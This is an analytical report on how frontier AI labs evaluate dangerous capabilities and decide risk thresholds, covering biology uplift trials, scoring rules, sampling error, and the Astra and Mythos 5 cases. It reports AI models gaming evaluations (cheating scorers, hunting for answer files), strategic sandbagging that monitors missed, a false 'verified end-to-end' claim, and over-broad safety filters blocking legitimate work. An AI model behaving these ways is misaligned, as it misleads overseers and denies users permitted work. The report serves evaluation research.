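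Hong and colleagues saw that few people had finished, so they combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made people less successful. The estimated probability that AI helped is about 85%. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

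Reflection AI ran a much smaller and cheaper trial. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used a competing model, Kimi K3. One expert marked the plans using a scheme of 14 weighted items that experts had written. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

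The trial cannot show that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons, as Reflection AI concluded. Every participant used a model, so there is no baseline for measuring uplift, and ten people per group are too few to rule out that a model helps a minority a great deal. The one high score could be luck, or it could come from the kind of person biosecurity specialists worry about.

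### How the biology results fit together

The VCT scores describe the model alone, UK AISI's figure describes people writing a plan, and the laboratory trial describes people doing physical work. A model can know more than a virologist and help a beginner write a plan without giving that beginner steady hands or the ability to spot unhealthy cells. The novices in the trial seem to have felt this, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People with models got further but rarely finished, as one would expect if models help most with the early, written part of the work and the main obstacle comes later.

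In the UK AISI study, models multiplied the odds of success on written plans by 4.7. If they had done the same for the laboratory work, about 19 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that models had a smaller effect on the physical work than on written plans.

The result is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would finish. The tasks turned out to be far harder, and so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Failing to detect a doubling is therefore little evidence that there wasn't one.

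The novices may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a photograph of their work, which could have shown the model what had gone wrong. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner would have had trouble noticing. Hong and colleagues think benchmarks may overstate what models can do for untrained people, and their trial may understate what a more practised novice could achieve. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have been enough.

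The trial used models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in its second half, so its results should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026. The newer VCT scores should not count as evidence that the result would now be different, because the 2025 models already beat the experts on that test and few of the people who used them in the trial finished.

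Transformer also reports that UK AISI's internal studies found that novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with access to AI. This doesn't contradict the trial, in which more than half of Hong's internet group succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. Without a comparison group, a study can't show whether people who succeeded with a model would have succeeded without it.

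### Drawing out a model's full ability

Every score also depends on elicitation, including how many attempts the model gets. In Reflection AI's results on agent tasks, Beam solved the DNA design task in 82.1% of completed attempts, but with three attempts at each of the ten sequences, it solved all ten at least once. On a harder task about the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, Beam's average score was 27.9%. Counting only its best attempt for each sequence raised this to 51.6% and moved Beam from eleventh to fifth among 13 models.

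When a test allows many attempts, models that differ greatly in reliability can get the same score. Meta counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, and its model solved 25% of the challenges by that rule. Its success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 2.5%, if it solved each of those challenges only once in ten attempts, to 25%, if it solved them every time. An attacker who can keep trying could use a model at either end of that range, but one who would be caught after a single failure could use only the more reliable model.

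Tools can affect scores as much as the number of attempts does. When Meta tested models on questions that depend on a particular scientific paper, a tool for searching the papers raised scores greatly. On the other tests in the same set, LAB-Bench, every model scored below the human experts. Prompts also affect scores. On a test of honesty, which is a propensity rather than a capability, Meta raised its model's score from 44.8% to 56.8% by telling it to reason through a fixed series of steps.

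Testers have to decide when to stop, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests matching their effort to what the relevant attacker could realistically achieve, with a margin for techniques that people find later. Meta assumed the attacker was not an expert in developing language models, so it did not retrain its model to remove the safeguards. This is hard to defend for a model whose weights anyone can download, because one expert could retrain it and share the result with everyone else. Meta says it intends to test for this in future.

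A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it than it would elsewhere.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Scoring rules can change a test's result. Beam made 30 attempts at the DNA design task, and two ran out of time. Reflection AI left these two out and reported a score of 82.1%. If it had counted them as failures, the score would have been 76.7%.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

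Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks. It completes four properly, fails three and cheats on three, for instance by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%. If the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, it is 70%. The first rule puts these tasks beyond the model's time horizon, and the other two put them within it. When the test has few longer tasks to help place the curve, a small change in the success rate can move the time horizon estimate by many hours.

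How to score attempts in which the model cheated depends on what the evaluator wants to know. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, an output counts only if the model was trying to do the task, so the evaluator should discard attempts in which it was trying to get a high score instead. But if a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, discarding those attempts overstates its ability. Counting them as failures gives a fair estimate of how often the model would complete tasks without cheating. In hacking tests, though, getting around the rules may itself demonstrate the dangerous skill, and scoring it as a failure would hide what the test was meant to find.

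Evaluators can detect cheating only by reading what the model did. When Reflection AI reviewed the records of its agent tasks, it found that Beam had searched the test environment for files that might contain the marking scheme or the expected answers. Beam found nothing useful, so the scores are still valid. If a tester had left the answers there, the scores would have measured something other than Beam's ability to do the tasks.

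### Sampling error

A test uses a limited number of questions, attempts or people, so another sample would have given a somewhat different score. UK AISI tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from beginning to end. One set of ten attempts produced three completions and another produced six. Ten attempts are so few that chance could explain the difference.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, the limits of the 95% interval are

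(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for three completions in ten and from about 31% to 83% for six in ten, so the two overlap a great deal. If the true success rate were 45% in both cases, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time. Testers would need roughly 40 attempts in each set to be reasonably sure of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

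Even in a small sample, three completions prove that the model can finish the attack, and one may be enough for a threshold that depends on whether a model can do something at all. The uncertainty from the small sample matters more for claims that one model is better than another or that the risk has doubled.

Repeating a test reduces only part of the error in its score. Reflection AI ran each biology test three times, so Beam gave 321 answers on the VCT, three to each of 107 questions. The repeats show how consistent a model is, but not how well it would do on other virology questions. With 107 questions, a score of 52% has a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points, and the best five models all scored between 50.5% and 56.4%. Because they all answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would be more precise than the separate margins suggest, but it would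 still be rash to call any one of them the best at virology.

Meta acknowledges that its published margins combine error from the choice of questions with error from variation in a model's answers. Human baselines also have sampling error, but Meta's results give the experts' VCT score as 22% with a margin of zero, even though another group of virologists could have scored differently.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

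A larger sample does not improve construct validity, because a precise score can still measure the wrong ability. If a virology exam rewarded guessing what the examiner wanted, a test with ten thousand questions would measure that guessing ability very precisely.

In Reflection AI's harder DNA task, Beam often submitted plans on the assumption that the grader would check only part of the work, and these plans earned little or no credit. Its low score therefore reflects this wrong assumption about grading as well as a lack of skill. A real attacker who told Beam plainly what had to work might get more from it than the score suggests.

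Tests of the same ability should also agree, but Beam's results in biology vary a good deal. Beam ranked first of the 13 models on a test of knowledge about dangerous human pathogens and joint third on the VCT. It came eighth on tests of molecular biology and of advanced biological reasoning, and eleventh on both agent tasks. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but the spread suggests that "biology" is several abilities, and that knowing a lot about viruses is poor evidence that a model can do design work reliably. A developer would probably have ranked Beam too high using only the question sets, and would have missed how much it knows using only the agent tasks.

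Benchmark designers often skip such checks. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models. *BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. These reviews cover benchmarks in general, and tests of dangerous capabilities could be better or worse. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members run many of those tests, says that developers often know too little about the validity of the benchmarks they use. Meta lists construct validity among the limitations of both its hacking and biology tests.

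The most demanding check is whether a score predicts what people can do with the model. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on the VCT and similar tests, so their trial gives some evidence against treating the VCT as a measure of help to novices. But all their models came from about the same period. To learn how much a higher score adds, researchers would have to repeat the trial with models that score much higher or lower. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

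## From test results to a threshold decision

Once testers have a score, the developer still has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's biology threshold describes novices who create a known threat with a model's help, while a virology exam measures how well the model answers questions. To use the exam score to make that decision, the developer needs to know how often a model that could help novices would do badly on the exam, and how often a model that couldn't help them would do well.

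### What a score changes

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much depends on those two rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the test a developer sees a 30% chance that its model is above the threshold. The developer expects a low score from 20% of models above the threshold and from 90% of models below it. If the model scores low, the chance that it is above the threshold falls to

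(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.69, or about 9%

The same calculation gives very different answers for other tests and results, always starting from 30%.

| Result | How often models above the threshold get it | How often models below get it | Chance of being above afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score on this test | 20% | 90% | 9% |
| High score on this test | 80% | 10% | 77% |
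| High score on a saturated test | 98% | 70% | 38% |
| Low score on a saturated test | 2% | 30% | 3% |
| Low score when many able models underperform | 60% | 90% | 22% |

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A high score then barely changes the estimated probability that a model is dangerous, because most harmless models score high too. A low score would still be very reassuring, but new models rarely get one. Developers can therefore keep using an old test to clear weak models long after it has stopped being useful for strong ones.

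The last row shows what happens if capable models often fail to show their ability, whether because of poor prompting or because they underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some reason to worry about the second cause. It reports that when testers told Astra to underperform strategically in evaluations, the model could do so without detection. OpenAI therefore can't rely on its monitors to catch a model that underperforms on purpose, though the result doesn't show that Astra does so without being told to.

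Running more tests helps only if the tests fail for different reasons. Two low scores from independent tests like the one in the example would lower the chance to about 2%. If both tests used the same weak prompts, the second low score might add almost no information.

Nobody can measure the rates in the table for a real threshold, because there is no large collection of models known to be above it. The starting figure of 30% is also a judgement. A colleague who fully agreed about the test's quality but started at 50% would still put the chance of danger at 18% after the low score, so publishing the score would not resolve the disagreement.

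### Evidence for "below" and evidence for "above"

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to show that nobody could get the dangerous performance out of it, even with better tools than the testers had. OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the purpose of such testing is to find an upper bound. It suggests adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much better elicitation or better tests would raise the result. If a model solved 30% of the tasks and the buffer was 20 points, the developer would decide as if it had solved 50%. The commentary found no such buffer in OpenAI's framework, although OpenAI plans to assume a conservative upper bound where it can't draw out an ability that a model is hiding.

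Developers can also base a threshold decision on a comparison with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, a model the company had already assessed. This comparison saves much work, but it assumes that a model that is weaker overall isn't stronger at the dangerous task being assessed. Reflection AI's Beam ranked first of 13 models on one biology test and eleventh on two others, which shows that this assumption can be unsafe.

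Meta made a different comparison for its Code World Model. The model solved ten of the 40 hacking challenges described earlier, while three models that anyone can already download solved between seven and eleven. Meta concluded that releasing its model was unlikely to add to existing risks. The comparison is reasonable support for that conclusion, but it is weak evidence that the model falls below an absolute threshold, since the scores would be just as similar if all four models were above it.

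Showing that a model is above a threshold can be much simpler than showing that it is below one. If the threshold concerns what a model can do without help, a few verified successes may be enough, even if the model fails elsewhere. The tester no longer has to worry that the tests missed some of the model's ability, but still has to check whether the model remembered the answer, whether a person helped, and whether the task was as hard as the threshold requires. It is harder to show that a model is above a threshold for helping novices, because testing the model alone can't show how much better people do with it.

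Many models fall between these two standards of proof. The developer has too much evidence of dangerous capabilities to call the model safe, but not enough to show that it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI was in this position with Astra in August 2026.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems on its own, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI cited expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, and said the evaluations indicated significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity. It called the evaluations preliminary, named no benchmark and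 gave no scores.

In response, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, the company still referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet it, and this time described the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the flaws or their solutions in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. All were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra gained the ability to run its own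 code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less text to do it. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. These are especially good evidence because Astra couldn't have memorised a published account of them.

Experts also led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a complete attack that escaped the sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer) and ran commands when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

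This is strong evidence that Astra can break into some well-defended systems. Concluding that it can break into "many" is a judgement. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. It did not say how many targets would be enough or how closely the experts guided the model, and it named no score that would have settled the question. It wrote that the investigation as a whole had led to the conclusion.

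The security company Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and reached a more qualified view. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34. On a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. Astra completed nine of the ten at least once. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that the capabilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

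Irregular's conclusion doesn't fit easily with the wording of OpenAI's threshold, but both sets of results can be right because the testers used different systems, which can be hardened to different degrees. For instance, one of the successful browser attacks in Irregular's tests was on a browser with its content sandbox switched off, whereas the attack in OpenAI's assessment escaped a sandbox. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't invalidate its successes in OpenAI's, but they make it less clear that Astra can break into many hardened systems. Irregular's difficulty groups are also only predictions. Sol solved a slightly larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Easy ones, so a model that fails every challenge in the top group may not be far from solving one.

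### Anthropic's decision on novel weapons

Anthropic had plentiful but conflicting evidence when it made its decisions about Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5.

The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make known weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models treats this threshold as met, although the automated tests gave mixed results. The model scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for experts. On one of two long virology tasks it scored 0.77, just short of the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and it fell well short of the mark on a test of evading DNA suppliers'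 checks. Anthropic attributed the 0.77 to shorter answers that left out details the marking scheme rewards. It would have treated the threshold as met by default anyway, because the model was generally stronger than earlier ones that it had been unable to show were below the threshold.

The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can substitute for the world-leading specialists whose scarcity Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing such weapons. The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might do this came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, devised defences against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three were plant pathology specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality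 and feasibility. Each team produced its plan in 16 hours. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

Anthropic infers that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but results from six teams are weak evidence for this. If both kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, and they could sometimes do so even if specialists kept a real advantage. The exercise also did not measure how large the specialists' lead would have been without the model, because all the teams had it.

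Anthropic weighed this against the model's weakness at open-ended ideas and its poor strategic judgement. Reviewers rarely saw an approach they considered new. The model sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but carried out the plan anyway. In another exercise, five teams of three worked on catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not check whether the biological designs would work. It also gave less weight to impressive test results because models tend to do worse in real work and getting the best science out of them still takes considerable expertise.

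The company concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true because the threshold concerns replacing a specialist. The model could help a weapons programme that already employs good scientists work faster and succeed more often, even if it could not replace the rarest expert.

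The result therefore depends heavily on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic had changed shortly before. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier system card, criticised a revision that replaced "significantly help" with a requirement to substitute for scarce experts. He called the new threshold strictly harder to meet and disputed the assumption that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters. Going by Anthropic's own description, Mythos 5 would seem to meet the threshold as previously worded.

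Anthropic based its safeguards only partly on the label. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers, automatic filters that pass requests about advanced biology to a less capable model. It kept its existing security for the model's weights, but conceded that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

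### Looking for a doubling of research speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. Models could become able to replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could dramatically speed up progress, which the company takes to mean a sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. In June Anthropic found that neither had happened.

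Tests played little part in this decision. Anthropic had used a set of research tasks to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't speed up research much. Mythos 5 beat the top human standard on all but one, so passing the tasks no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones. Scores were so high that a large error in one task made no difference. Anthropic found that scores on a task about training a small language model had varied with the processor each run used. When it repeated the test on fixed hardware, the score of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, rose from a 42-fold speed-up to a 61-fold one. Both are far above the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of human work.

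To judge whether the model could replace staff, the company relied mainly on its own experience of using it. It reviewed 886 everyday uses and published examples of mistakes a competent colleague would not make, such as the model telling a user that a change was "verified end-to-end" without having run it. These examples are good evidence against full replacement, because an employer would still need people to catch such errors. They are much weaker evidence against a doubling of speed, because a fast assistant that makes mistakes can still save its users a lot of time.

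To measure the speed of progress, Anthropic used an index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Mythos Preview scored 158.9 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Both scores are above the earlier trend by a similar amount, which Anthropic interprets as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. It argues that if AI progress were accelerating itself, Mythos 5 should have been further above the trend than Mythos Preview. Two models are little evidence for distinguishing a single jump from a faster rate of progress, and the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap widely.

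The index also can't show what would have happened without AI. If research problems became hard enough to halve the rate of unaided progress, and AI doubled the speed of research, the index would stay on its old trend. To detect the doubling, Anthropic would need to estimate how fast its staff would have worked without AI. Anthropic says its internal measures of this kind show a meaningful acceleration, well short of a doubling. It has published some of these measures and withheld others for competitive reasons.

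METR tested an early version of the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and it considered the results consistent with progress on the existing trend. Its confidence came partly from additional information from Anthropic. METR said a better assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

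### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Whether a developer should act before the evidence is settled depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model without strong safeguards would be 20 times as bad as putting them on a harmless one, and that the safeguards work. The developer should then add them if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The low score in the earlier example left a 9% chance, so that model would still need safeguards. If leaving out needed safeguards were only five times as bad, the cut-off would be 1 in 6, or about 17%, and the same model would not need them. Because the acceptable chance of error varies, a developer that says it has "ruled out" a danger should state what chance of being wrong it accepts.

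The Astra case is a good argument for acting early. OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it confirmed that the model was Critical. If it had waited, work on the model would have continued under weaker security for those 25 days. The delay would have mattered especially because a model with these abilities can do damage during training and testing, before any customer has access.

Some of the burden falls on people doing legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake ordinary activity for misuse and slow or stop it, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Software developers using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface may simply find that a task has ended. The restrictions also delay defenders who would use the model to find flaws before attackers do.

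Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad biology filters in order to release the model sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a further reduction in November, when Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says that the newer safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, a large share of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

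Precaution can also make a label uninformative. If a developer applies it to 98% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones, outsiders learn no more from it than they did from the saturated test. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold has moved in this direction, since a strong new model now gets the label unless there is compelling evidence against it. Customers and regulators can't tell from the label whether one such model is more dangerous than another. The developer also has less reason to find out. Anthropic acknowledges that once it has the necessary safeguards in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold.

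Developers can avoid much of this by announcing that they are treating a model as dangerous separately from any finding that it is dangerous. OpenAI did this with Astra, and the trade press reported the distinction. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI was therefore able to add safeguards early without changing what the label means. This approach works only if the developer keeps testing after adding the safeguards.

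### What outside reviewers make of the evidence

Reviewers outside the companies often accept a developer's conclusion while doubting the reasoning behind it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low. Mowshowitz's own review of the November system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes threshold decisions as largely a matter of "vibes". By his account, the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little, and someone decides whether that is enough. He thinks most of the decisions are good.

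Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold for novel weapons. In one new exercise, teams used the model to write reports on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without it, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has not said what number would have changed its mind. Without one, a model could pass the danger point through a series of modest improvements, with no single result that looks alarming, and he doubts that the present method would detect this in time.

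According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the biology threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework has the same gap, because it doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

Mowshowitz rejects outright Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for research speed. He cites a METR report, published a few days before the system card, which estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The estimate was for a more recent internal model, but he considers it reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2. METR had also tested an early relative of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version.

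If the standard was still a doubling, the central estimate of 1.9 is just below it and the upper end of the range is well above it. A developer could fairly say that the evidence did not show a doubling. But the developer could not have ruled one out, so under the rule OpenAI applied to Astra in August, it would have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

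## Listed capabilities that lack tests

Mowshowitz could dispute Anthropic's decision on research speed because METR had estimated that speed. For some listed capabilities, nobody has published a comparable estimate. Readers can easily miss these gaps because developers report the tests they ran and seldom mention tests that don't exist. An auditor can find the gaps by checking whether each entry on a capability list has relevant tests.

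The auditor also has to judge how good the tests are. A test on the right subject may measure whether a model is willing to do something when the entry concerns whether it is able to, or it may be so easy that every current model passes.

### Sorting 194,955 questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in six benchmarks bear on each of the 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the EU Code of Practice. To choose the benchmarks, they started with those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google use in their public reports, then dropped any that test only coding or mathematics. They added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the reports used, to see whether a newer benchmark would fit the Code better.

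| Benchmark | Questions | Subject | Questions on hacking or CBRN threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Academic and professional exams in 57 subjects | 45 |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Social bias | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Everyday reasoning | 1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | Mixed tasks that earlier models found difficult | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Difficult questions written by experts | 2 |
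| TruthfulQA | 790 | Questions that invite false answers | 0 |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the sorting. To check it, researchers labelled 597 of the questions themselves, with at least 30 from each benchmark, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They compared three models with these human labels and chose the one that agreed best. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

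κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.75 would mean that Gemini and the humans agreed 90% of the time.

The model assigned 104,640 questions to the tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact), 56,249 to discriminatory bias and 36,258 to unreliable performance. One question can count towards several entries. Prandi and colleagues emphasise the average share across the six benchmarks, which is 61.6% for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliability. Across all the questions pooled together, hallucination's share falls to 54% and bias comes second with 29%, because BBQ is large and almost entirely about bias.

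Either way, few questions test the dangerous capabilities. The model found 31 questions on offensive hacking, 17 on CBRN threats and five on autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication and self-improvement, or automated AI research. It also found none on two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them.

### How far the zeros reach

The zeros are probably correct. In the sample that researchers labelled by hand, the model found 76% of their capability labels. If there were five questions on evading oversight and the model had a 24% chance of missing each, it would miss all five less than once in a thousand times. However, this assumes that the model recognises rare subjects as well as common ones. The check couldn't test that assumption, because a random sample of 597 questions would most likely contain none of the 17 CBRN questions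 among the 194,955. A better reason to believe the zeros is that academic exams are unlikely to include questions about escaping oversight.

Prandi and colleagues conclude from the zeros that there is no standardised method for detecting the emergence of these capabilities. This conclusion is less secure, because they looked only at general benchmarks. They left out tests from SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, even though their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. RepliBench, which tests abilities needed for self-replication, appeared in April 2025, four months before their paper.

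They reply that specialised evaluations are often confidential, so the public can't hold a company to them. This is a fair complaint about tests that outsiders can't repeat, but developers publish many of the results, and a regulator could ask to see more. The audit does support the paper's narrower conclusion that a developer can't show it has assessed the Code's risks just by citing the usual public benchmarks.

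The large counts are also less informative than they look. MMLU supplies 88,648 of the hallucination questions because the sorting treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, even though the model may not have known the answer. TruthfulQA's 738 questions, which were written to draw out false statements, are probably more informative. Most of the 9,502 questions on handling several kinds of media contain only text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. Many of the 813 misalignment questions are about theories of ethics, which a badly misaligned model could know well.

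The sorting assigned 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam to the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number to hallucination. Prandi and colleagues infer from this that the exam's designers gave harmful tendencies high priority. It seems more likely that the sorting model attached the same set of labels to any difficult question, since exam questions with correct answers are a poor way to measure whether a model is inclined to do harm. The human-labelled sample included only 30 questions from this benchmark.

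The researchers also grouped the entries under the Code's four specified risks, using their own judgement because the Code doesn't link the two lists. They matched 88.2% of the questions to harmful manipulation and 0.4% to loss of control. But almost all of the questions matched to manipulation are about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of all questions, are directly about manipulation, persuasion or deception. The benchmarks therefore cover manipulation almost as poorly as the other three risks.

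Counting the questions also undervalues the test formats that best suit dangerous capabilities. Adding Cybench, the set of 40 public hacking challenges that Meta used, would more than double the number of hacking questions but raise their share of the total by only 0.02 percentage points. Each challenge counts the same as an MMLU question, which takes one answer, even though a challenge can take a model many steps.

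### What specialised tests cover

Meta ran specialised tests on its Code World Model, and they cover biology well but chemistry much less, although Meta's report treats "chemical and biological" as one category. For one private biology test, experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, wrote 60 laboratory protocols for them, and turned these into 400 multiple-choice questions about missing steps and faulty sequences. The model answered 43.6% correctly. The only test devoted to chemical weapons appears to be the 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions in WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

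Meta lists gaps in its hacking tests, including cloud systems, attacks that need long coordination, and a realistic company network with defenders who respond. It reported no tests of self-replication or automated AI research, but neither is on its own list. It did test whether the model resists correction or seeks power and found nothing concerning, but it withheld the results because it considered the research too immature to interpret. An auditor would have to count both as tested but without usable evidence.

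In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a model's contribution to misuse from beginning to end. They tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology in three stages: what a model knows, how well it resists pressure for harmful help over five rounds of conversation, and how usable its answers are when it complies. Earlier benchmarks usually measured only one of these, each on different models, so nobody could combine their results.

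To score knowledge, they used a method from educational testing that takes the difficulty of each question into account. The chance that a model answers a four-choice question correctly is

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and 0.25 is the chance of guessing right. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance. The formula puts models on a common scale, but what the scale measures depends on the questions. Jin and colleagues checked theirs against a list of 18 classes of chemical and biological capability, which is the same kind of audit at a finer level. Of 3,773 knowledge questions, 3,469 were general science. Only 304 concerned a specific hazard, and fewer than 40 of those were about biology. Six of the 18 classes had no knowledge question at all, and chemical synthesis had one. A less detailed audit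 would have recorded thousands of questions on chemical and biological threats.

The general questions are still somewhat useful as a proxy. When the researchers scored only the 304 hazard-specific questions, the models ranked in nearly the same order, although accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points on average.

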